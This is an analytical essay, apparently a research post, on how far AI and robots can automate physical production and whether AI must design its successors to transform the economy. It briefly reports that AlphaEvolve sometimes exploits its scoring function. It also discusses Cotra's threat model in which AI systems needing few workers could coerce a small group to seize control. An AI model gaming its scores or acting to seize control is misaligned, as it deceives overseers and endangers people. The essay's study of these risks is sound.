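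Better design can also make up for shortages elsewhere in the chain. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems, based on the chips' rated power. At that ratio, a data centre with 100 megawatts for its chips could do work that would otherwise take 150 to 190 megawatts. These were laboratory results. As of August, OpenAI was still testing the chip for production and expected to install only a limited number by the end of 2026.

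### Chip fabrication and data centres

OpenAI depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture the chip. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the manufacturing process as TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Designing chips faster doesn't let TSMC make more of them. Cotra says that AI companies now do some of their own chip design but that TSMC remains the bottleneck for fabrication, and expects demand to outgrow TSMC's capacity within a year or two.

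Machines do much of the work inside a chip plant. Policy Gradients points out that people can't move the wafers without contaminating or damaging them. Lee expects that most routine tasks are already automated and that people are there largely to fix machines when something goes wrong. If so, replacing them would save wages but might not make the plant much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come mainly from building more plants, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet demand from AI companies. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that efforts to move chip production to America run short of people with the right training. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the shortage is of expertise that nobody has written down. He says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

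Finished chips go into servers, and Foxconn has planned to use humanoid robots at this stage. In October 2025, *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (Reuters, 2025) reported that the robots would work on lines that build AI servers for Nvidia. By April 2026 the plan was for "fewer than 10", according to a Foxconn engineer quoted in *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026). At a trade show that spring, Foxconn's robots moved parts and fastened screws. A handful of robots on one line is a trial, and the tasks they demonstrated, though useful, are execution.

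### Industrial robots and humanoids

Most robots in factories are not humanoid. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones, 59 percent of them in China. Since the total rose by about 410,000, nearly a third of the new robots in effect replaced old ones.

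At 9 percent a year, the number of robots would double in about eight years. The federation forecasts that installations will grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year. The industry is therefore planning for steady growth, far slower than the yearly doubling that Binder and Forethought think possible once machines do all the work.

The number of robots is also a poor measure of how well they cope with change. Xiaomi's highly automated phone plants, like Fanuc's robot factories, need people to reprogram them when the product changes, according to Policy Gradients. Engineers have started to add AI vision to industrial arms so that the arms can correct their own movements, but so far this works only for repetitive, predictable actions.

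Humanoid robots are supposed to be more adaptable, but there are far fewer of them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids (over 140 centimetres tall) at about 7,000 in 2025, or roughly one for every 86 industrial robots installed. Most of their uses are still specialised, people often have to control them remotely, and the federation sees no strong business case for them in industry yet.

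### Do humanoid robots build humanoid robots?

Several companies have said their humanoids would help build more humanoids. In February 2025, Apptronik and the contract manufacturer Jabil announced a pilot in which Apptronik's robot, Apollo, would work in Jabil's factories, including on the lines that make Apollo, "paving the way for Apollo to build Apollo". The planned tasks were simple and repetitive, such as sorting and inspecting parts, carrying them to the line and putting together small assemblies. People designed the robot and the line, so even in a completely successful pilot, Apollo would have been helping to build copies of an existing design.

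By July 2026, Apptronik's main effort was still teaching its robots to work. Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot, opens Robot Park* (2026) describes the current model, Apollo 2, as a platform for collecting training data, which it does partly on its own and partly under remote human control. Some of these robots were at customers' sites, but the commercial version, Apollo 3, had not been released. Nothing in the article suggests that Apollo robots were building other Apollo robots in any quantity.

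Figure, an American maker of humanoids, similarly promised in *BotQ*, its 2025 announcement of a new factory, that its humanoids would help build other humanoids within the year. Much of the automation described in the announcement did not involve humanoids. A dispenser greased the gearboxes more accurately than a person with a grease gun, and a robot picked up, scanned and tested battery cells.

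In 2026, Figure reported that its factory had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days and had delivered over 350 robots. It said the robots go to research, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses. It did not list work on its own production line. At one robot an hour, the factory would make at most 8,760 a year even if it never stopped, which is fewer than the 12,000 Figure announced. Slightly over 80 percent of the robots passed the final tests the first time, and the rest needed more work.

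Readers have good reason to wait for production figures before believing such announcements. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already doing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) about a single robot, which had practised picking up and placing parts outside working hours until some time in March, when it began doing the same task during live production.

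Chinese factories are now producing humanoid robots in larger numbers. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou opened in September 2026 with a capacity of 10,000 a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At one robot every ten minutes, the line would make 48 in an eight-hour shift and need about 208 shifts to make 10,000. If it could run day and night without people, it could make more than 52,000 a year. The plant's publicity says that "robots build robots" there, but *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) says only that robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage.

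Another Chinese company, PrimeBOT, had made 10,000 humanoids by mid-November. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) says the line's capacity rose from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days, and that the company made its second 5,000 robots in two weeks. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because 240 a day is only 3,360 in two weeks. PrimeBOT may have other lines or have expanded again, but the source is a short promotional item from state media.

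If we take the rise from 10 to 240 at face value, capacity doubled about every eight days. This is far faster than any estimate of how quickly robots could copy themselves, because PrimeBOT's robots aren't copying themselves. A company can open an assembly line quickly if other companies already make the motors, chips and batteries. Figure, for example, had to approve hundreds of suppliers. The final assembly line does the last and most visible part of a much longer job, as in NASA's example of a row of robots that each lacked only a fuse.

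### Drexler's case for specialised machines

In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that simple machines that nobody calls robots already perform most of the movements in a modern factory. He thinks humanoids at workstations are the wrong thing to picture. They would take over the jobs left to people in buildings designed for people, but automating the design of production machinery would bring a larger gain.

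Suppose a product takes 1,000 separate motions to make. One way is to have 1,000 general-purpose robots, each of which makes a whole product by itself. Another is a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion and pass the product on. If all the machines move at the same speed, both arrangements produce equally fast. But Drexler supposes that a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. The chain then makes

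100 × 10 = 1,000

times as much for the same money.

Factories don't use such chains for everything because someone has to design all those devices. Suppose that a robot costs £10,000, a simple device costs £100 and designing each device costs £20,000. A chain of 1,000 devices then costs £20.1 million, nearly all of it for design. The same money would buy 2,010 robots, which could make about 20 percent as much as the chain. So the chain is worth building only for a company that would use more than a fifth of its capacity. If AI cut the cost of design to £2,000 per device, the chain would cost £2.1 million and be worth building for a company that used just over 2 percent of its capacity.

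Cheaper design would therefore make mass-production methods worthwhile for much smaller quantities, even if robots' hands did not improve. Replacing the whole line when the product changed, which is the weakness of the Fanuc and Xiaomi plants, would also be cheaper. Drexler expects AI to design machines to suit the available tools. Computer-controlled cutters and 3D printers would make the parts, and people would help with assembly where necessary.

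Drexler cites a BBC News example that suggests how large the savings could be. A Chinese company wanted to sell a chess-playing robot, but the arm that moved the pieces would have raised the price to about $40,000. The company's head, a Mr Tang, said that using AI to help with engineering and manufacturing had cut the cost to $1,000. This is one company's account of its own product, and it doesn't show how much an ordinary redesign would have saved.

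Policy Gradients makes a related comparison with the change from steam to electricity. Factories at first put electric motors where the steam engines had been and gained little. The large gains came later, when engineers rearranged the floor around the flow of production. Humanoid robots may be useful in the same limited way as those first motors, since they fit into existing factories with little rebuilding.

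Drexler calls the assembly of unique machines one of the hardest tasks to automate and also one of the least important, because factories need it so rarely. This is convincing as a point about the cost of production, since a person who spends a week setting up a line that runs for years adds almost nothing to the cost of each product. But the line never starts if nobody does that week's work, so rare tasks matter a great deal to whether machines could keep production going without people.

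### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, and it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. At first it might run more copies by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to mine, manufacture and build, and find substitutes when materials ran short.

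This is a demanding version of the removal test, because output must keep growing after the people are gone. It resembles full closure of materials, energy and control, but over centuries it would also require new science and new designs. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

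Lee argues that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company grew, but its robots did not become widespread, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. Self-driving taxis also work, but their makers still need years to build cars and get permission to run them. Once someone has a humanoid robot as capable as a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

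Cotra asked in reply whether a clear trend of doubling each year would be worth extrapolating. In the table, we extrapolate such a trend from the 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, ignoring earlier sales and assuming that none of the robots wears out.

| Yearly growth in sales | Total by end of 2030 | Total by end of 2035 | Year the total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145,000 | 1.2 million | 2046 |
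| 100% (doubling) | 441,000 | 14 million | 2038 |
| 200% (tripling) | 2.5 million | 620 million | 2034 |

If sales doubled every year, the total sold would reach 100 million after 13 years, which is within Lee's range for scaling up. So Cotra and Lee disagree less about how fast production can grow than about whether the right kind of robot exists yet. Cotra thinks the main limit on today's humanoids is their "brains", which could improve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too, especially the hands, which lack a person's sense of touch and fine control. For humanoids to meet Cotra's ten-year date, sales would have to more than double each year, or a fairly small number of robots would have to be enough.

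### Repair and reliability

Lee objects that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying. Suppose there are a million such robots and each repair takes a technician eight hours. A technician who works 2,000 hours a year can do 250 repairs, so the robots would need 208,000 technicians. If they broke down once a year instead, 4,000 would be enough.

If robots could repair one another, about 47,500 of them, less than 5 percent, could keep the million running by working day and night at a technician's speed. If clumsy hands made them ten times slower, nearly half of the robots would be needed for repairs. The robots might therefore keep themselves running despite frequent breakdowns if they had good hands and a supply of spare parts, or despite poor hands if they rarely broke down.

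Figure's experience suggests that software can take over diagnosis before robots take over repair. Its monitoring system now finds the cause of a fault within minutes, and its robots can keep working in a limited way after some failures. When a part keeps failing in use, an engineering team uses that information to revise the hardware.

### Tacit knowledge

Lee also doubts that machines would have the necessary knowledge. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the equipment and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers know things that no book contains, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

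Cotra gives two replies. Companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. More capable AI would also be better at learning from textbooks and by trial and error, so it could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then improve. The first reply answers Lee's example fairly well for chip plants, since his example assumes the experts vanish before any AI has learned from them. It is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain. Collier, the moderator, asked who would bother to train AI on all of their work when each task is worth so little. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn many physical tasks at once, much as language models learned to write code and essays from the same broad training. The first reply therefore depends on robotics advancing as Cotra expects.

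Another route avoids most of these problems. Cotra thinks very advanced AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades. We can infer almost nothing about how likely this is from sales of humanoid robots.

### How many people would AI still need?

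Machines might need far fewer people long before they could do without people entirely. Cotra suggests a milestone at which AI directs a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces to do whatever physical work is left. This is Forethought's AI-directed labour on a very small scale. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through willing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people because the work is spread across so many places.

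Cotra wants to track how many people AI systems would need for physical production because this affects the risk that the systems could seize control. If they needed tens of millions of people, they would need the cooperation of much of society, but if they needed a few hundred or a few thousand, coercing or recruiting a small group might be enough.

In the meantime, Cotra would look for machines of any kind taking over more steps in the chain. Lee would look mainly at humanoids, because he expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and leave a person to carry the parts and make repairs. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. PrimeBOT's 10,000 robots already exceed the federation's worldwide figure for 2025, although some may be too short to count as full-size. By Lee's standard, this is some evidence for an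 earlier date, but it would be much stronger evidence if the robots were doing paid work without anyone controlling them.

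## Must AI design its own successors to be transformative?

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work of developing AI, but machines still couldn't run a mine or a chip plant without people. How much that matters depends on whether AI must design its own successors before it can transform the economy, and whether a transformation will follow once it does. These two claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for them is quite different.

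### Transformation with people as the designers

The usual definition of transformative AI, Karnofsky's, is AI that changes the world on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This casts doubt on the idea that self-design is necessary, because machines designed nothing in either revolution. People designed every steam engine, including the ones that pumped water out of coal mines so that miners could dig fuel for more steam engines. Machines that people designed have therefore transformed the world at least once, though it took generations.

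In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue on economic grounds that AI would add more to growth by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research. They accept that AI used only for research would probably still add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and about the same to public research, together roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more machinery and buildings, and much of the rest from factors such as better management and learning on the job. They also estimate that output responds about five times as strongly to extra labour as to extra research. On that estimate, research would have to grow by 61 percent to raise output as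 much as a 10 percent increase in labour would (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

This accounting probably understates research's contribution, since companies buy more machines partly because research has made them worth buying. If a third of all income goes to the owners of machines, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output per worker by 1.5 percent once companies have bought the extra machines. Even then, research would account for only 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or just under a third.

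It is harder to say which input AI can increase more easily. A company that wants 61 percent more AI researchers needs chips, but increasing labour across the economy by 10 percent means adding nurses, drivers and builders, which requires robots that nobody can make yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by under 5 percent a year, and that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. It therefore forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments take a long time. Past data can't rule this out, because research effort has never grown that fast.

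Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be among the first jobs to be automated. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

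Erdil and Barnett's argument is weaker for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers, where failed experiments are fairly cheap. Salaries are also high, and the companies that build AI know this work better than any other kind. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, whereas humanoid robots have barely started paid work. In 2025, Erdil and Barnett could also say that automating parts of research had not caused any dramatic acceleration, but that is harder to say now that METR has found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. Still, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet fully automate AI research.

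Copying is a separate reason to think AI need not design its own successors to be transformative. Binder calculates that machines that did every job in production could double output about once a year without new inventions. That would easily pass the test of 30 percent growth a year. It might not pass a test based on productivity, but human engineers could work on raising productivity.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky admits that if AI could do only 99 percent of what scientific progress requires, the last 1 percent might hold everything up. But he thinks fully automating a few activities could be enough. His example is AI that develops ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers in space. The example is a good reason to think AI needn't do every job. But it doesn't support the view that people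 can go on doing the designing, because in it AI develops each new generation of machines.

### When human designers become scarce

The main argument on the other side is that if people had to design every step, they would soon be the scarcest input. Suppose an automated country opens 10,000 factories in a year, and each needs 50 engineers for a year to adapt the plans to its site and suppliers. That takes 500,000 engineers, and if the economy doubles every year, it will take 16 million in the sixth year. Even if 99 in 100 factories can reuse existing plans unchanged, this delays the shortage by less than seven years.

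The arithmetic seems right, but by then the economy would have grown 32-fold in the first case and more than 3,000-fold in the second. So human designers would eventually hold back growth, but well after most people would have agreed that AI had transformed the economy.

Lasting acceleration requires new designs, but people can supply them too, as NASA's team did for the lunar factory. AI has to take over the design work only if people can't do it fast enough.

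AI design could matter most in getting started, because nobody has built the robots that Binder's calculation assumes. If people would need 40 years to develop them and AI could do it in five, AI design would bring the transformation forward by 35 years without being necessary for it. Even then, the AI wouldn't have to design better AI, since a design program that never changed could still work on robots, mines and medicines.

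### Evolved robots

We can test whether self-design is enough to make AI transformative by looking at the effects of systems that have already designed other machines or improved themselves.

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved robots in a simulation and then built some of the best designs. Each robot consisted of bars, motors that changed the length of some bars, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. A run started with 200 empty designs. The program favoured designs that travelled further, altered them at random, and put the results back into the population. An alteration might split a bar or connect a neuron to one. The first designs that could move usually appeared after tens of generations.

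After a program had evolved designs in simulation for 300 to 600 generations, a 3D printer made the bodies of three robots in 12 to 22 hours each, and people snapped in the motors. One robot crawled 38.4 centimetres, almost exactly as far as in the simulation. Adjusted for scale, the others crawled 22.5 centimetres instead of 59.6 and 23.4 instead of 85.1, because their limbs slipped on the real floor. Some designs were symmetrical even though the score did not reward symmetry. People chose the parts, the score and the rules of the simulated world, but the program produced the method of crawling.

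*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes experiments that avoided the problem of inaccurate simulation by testing every design in the real world. A robot arm, the "mother robot", glued small robots together from motorised and wooden cubes and moved each one to a test area, where a camera recorded how far it travelled. A program then altered and combined the building instructions, favouring those of the faster robots. Each of the five experiments had ten generations of ten robots, and speeds rose by more than 40 percent in all five. In one, the average speed of the best three robots rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres a second.

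People took the robots apart after each test and cleaned off the glue. The arm also limited what could evolve, because it couldn't lift more than 550 grams or steady a wobbly robot while adding the next cube. When people held the robots steady in the last experiment, the designs became more varied. But the arm was the same in every generation. None of the robots it built could pick up a cube, so however fast they became, they didn't make the next generation any easier to design or build.

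In both projects, the system designed new robots, but none of them took over the system's work. The projects are good evidence that machines can design machines without having much effect on the world, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if each new machine were a better designer than the one that made it.

### Programs that design AI

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a neural network's structure. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) popularised a version in which a controller network proposed other networks for recognising images. For each layer, the controller chose the filter height and width, each from 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. These choices alone give 64 combinations per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible designs. Computers trained each proposed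 network, and the controller learned to favour the kinds that scored well.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, and led to one with an error rate of 3.65 percent. The best human design of a similar kind had 3.74 percent, so the gain was nine images in 10,000. Another human design in the same comparison had a lower rate than both, at 3.46 percent.

Later searches were more successful. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural Architecture Search* that automated methods have beaten the best human designs on many tasks. They add that researchers modelled most popular search spaces on the best human designs, which makes a good network easier to find but a truly new one less likely. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that even a randomly chosen network can do well in a well-designed space, so the space's designers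 may deserve some of the credit. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that the gap between human and automated designs was smaller than researchers often claimed.

Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve comes closer to working on its own successors. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the basis for further changes (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). One change made a calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5 percent of that time. If each new Gemini found another saving of that size, ten generations would cut training time by less than 10 percent.

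People still decide what AlphaEvolve works on. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user writes a problem statement, a starting program and a scoring function, which AlphaEvolve can't modify. It can sometimes exploit the scoring function, though, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that happens to score highly.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic had used it to make its routes 10.4 percent more efficient. These gains are useful, but many of them come from designing things other than AI, and software can score all of them.

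*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example of self-improvement. A Gödel machine, the theoretical idea behind Hein and Condat's design machine, changes its own program only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on programming problems instead. Their system picks a coding agent from an archive, and the agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

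After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in existing software, up from 20 percent at the start. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves a more precise tool for editing files and begun to try several solutions and pick the best. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents.

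But the agents changed only the code around a language model, not the model itself. People had also chosen the problems and the rules for picking which agent to modify next. In principle the agents could have rewritten the code for training a new model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because of the cost and complexity. Even without this step, a run took about two weeks and produced an agent roughly as good as the best open-source one that people had made.

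Researchers have since revised the selection rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents based partly on how productive their whole line of descendants is. That makes sense if the aim is continued improvement, since an agent that programs well might still be poor at designing other programming agents.

| System | What it designed | What people fixed | Gain | Could the result take over the designing? |
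|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipson and Pollack's robots | Bodies and controllers | Parts, simulation, distance score | From no movement to crawling | No |
| Brodbeck and colleagues' robots | Shapes and movements | Cubes, robot arm, speed score | Over 40% faster | No |
| Zoph and Le's search | Image-recognition networks | Menu of layers, accuracy score | 0.09 points fewer errors | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, some of which help train Gemini | Problem, starting program, score | 1% less training time | Indirectly, through later Gemini models |
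| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own agent code | Language model, problems, selection rules | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Yes |

Only the last system clearly produced successors that could do their maker's job, and only for one kind of work. So designing a successor is not enough to make an AI transformative. These cases can't show what a far more capable system would do, especially one that could also train new models and choose its own problems.

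### Would skill at AI research carry over to other work?

Even AI that could do all AI research might be bad at much else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at tasks it can practise, and that AI companies don't have the data to let it practise most tasks. Programming is unusual because the internet contains vast amounts of code. For most other work, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

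More efficient learning won't help if the data doesn't exist, and Reed doubts that simulations can supply it. A company can't look up how many people will buy a new kettle, because many buyers won't know they want it until they see it in a shop. Automatic scores are also a poor substitute for customers. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If the same were true of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, maintainers would have accepted its solutions to only slightly more than a quarter of the problems.

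Toner and colleagues report that some participants in the CSET workshop thought it obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others thought it would first need costly data from each field. Much depends on sample efficiency, which is how well a system learns from limited data, and on how much a field relies on serial experiments, where researchers need the result of one trial before they can plan the next.

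There is some evidence that skill can carry over from one subject to another when software can mark the answers. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 percent of the problems on another programming test, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. AlphaEvolve has helped with gene sequencing and electricity grids as well as data centres. These results aren't much evidence that skill would also carry over to negotiation or running a company.

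People are a better counterexample to Reed. A new manager learns the job in a year or two from far fewer examples than the internet contains, so AI that learned as efficiently might need only a short time in each job. Reed replies that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether they had found such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. That seems too strong. Researchers could, for instance, keep all material about chess or tax law out of a model's training and then measure how fast it learns the subject. But this would work best for subjects with clear right answers, so Reed's objection still partly holds.

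Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments, even if each one takes just as long. If testing a bearing takes six months and human engineers usually need eight rounds, they will finish in four years, while AI that needed only two rounds would finish in one. Simulation is already common in robotics, and Toner and colleagues mention automated laboratories in materials science, which could also shorten each round.

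Reed's argument is about the order of events. He expects AI to gain most of its abilities through use across the economy instead of in a sealed data centre. If he is right, wide automation would have to come before or alongside superhuman ability in most fields, and outsiders would see it coming. He doesn't think AI will stay narrow, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years.

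### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its economic effects to unfold over decades even if the technology advances quickly. Companies have to find uses for it, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. Factories took a long time to benefit from electric motors for similar reasons. On this view, even if AI designed a new successor every week, hospitals might still take years to change how they work.

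One reply is that AI is unusually easy to adopt, because it is software and, according to Epoch AI, its price is falling 13-fold a year. That helps most where the obstacle is cost, and much less where it is a licence or a union agreement. Another reply is that AI companies needn't wait for their customers to adopt AI. Reed thinks they might take over whole industries themselves, one at a time. A new company designed around AI has no old routines to change, but it would still need permits, buildings and suppliers, so this makes slow adoption less certain without removing the main reasons for it.

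### Design, range and self-supply

These arguments suggest that three properties matter separately: whether machines design their successors, how wide a range of tasks they can do, and how much of their own input they supply. If they are separate, some cases should have one or two of these properties without the rest.

| Case | Machines design their successors? | Wide range of tasks? | Supplies its own inputs? | Likely result |
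|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Partly | No | No | Better coding agents |
| Machines do most jobs, but people design and build them | No | Yes | No | A large gain that levels off |
| Lunar factory with a fixed design and no imports | No | No | Yes | Fast copying until something runs short |
| AI does most jobs and designs its successors, but people make its chips | Yes | Yes | No | Fast progress until chips run short |
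| Binder's automated economy | No | Yes | Yes | Output doubles about every year |
| Lunar factory that also redesigns itself | Yes | No | Yes | Faster growth, but few services for people |

Most of these cases are hypothetical, and the properties are less independent than the table suggests. To supply all its inputs, a factory needs machines that can mine, refine metals and make chips, so self-supply takes fairly broad skills, though not nursing or teaching. AI that could do nearly every job could presumably do AI research too, but the people in charge would decide whether it then designed its successors. An agent can, however, rewrite its own code without being able to do anything else on the list.

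Redesign can also make up for robots' inability to make all their own parts. Suppose robots make 90 percent of each new robot and people make the other 10 percent, and people can increase their output by only 3 percent a year. With a fixed design, yearly robot production can't grow faster than 3 percent either, so it takes about 23 years to double. If a new design halves the share that people have to make, the same supply of human-made parts is enough for twice as many robots. Machines that could find such a design every year could double production every year while still depending on people for some parts.

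The range of tasks an AI can do matters less if the transformation is political rather than economic. Karnofsky's detailed definition allows for AI that drives a transition through surveillance or autonomous weapons. A government could gain a decisive advantage from AI that was good only at designing better AI, breaking into computers and controlling drones, even if the rest of the economy hardly changed. The government would still need chips and drones, but it might be able to buy or seize enough of them without automating their production.
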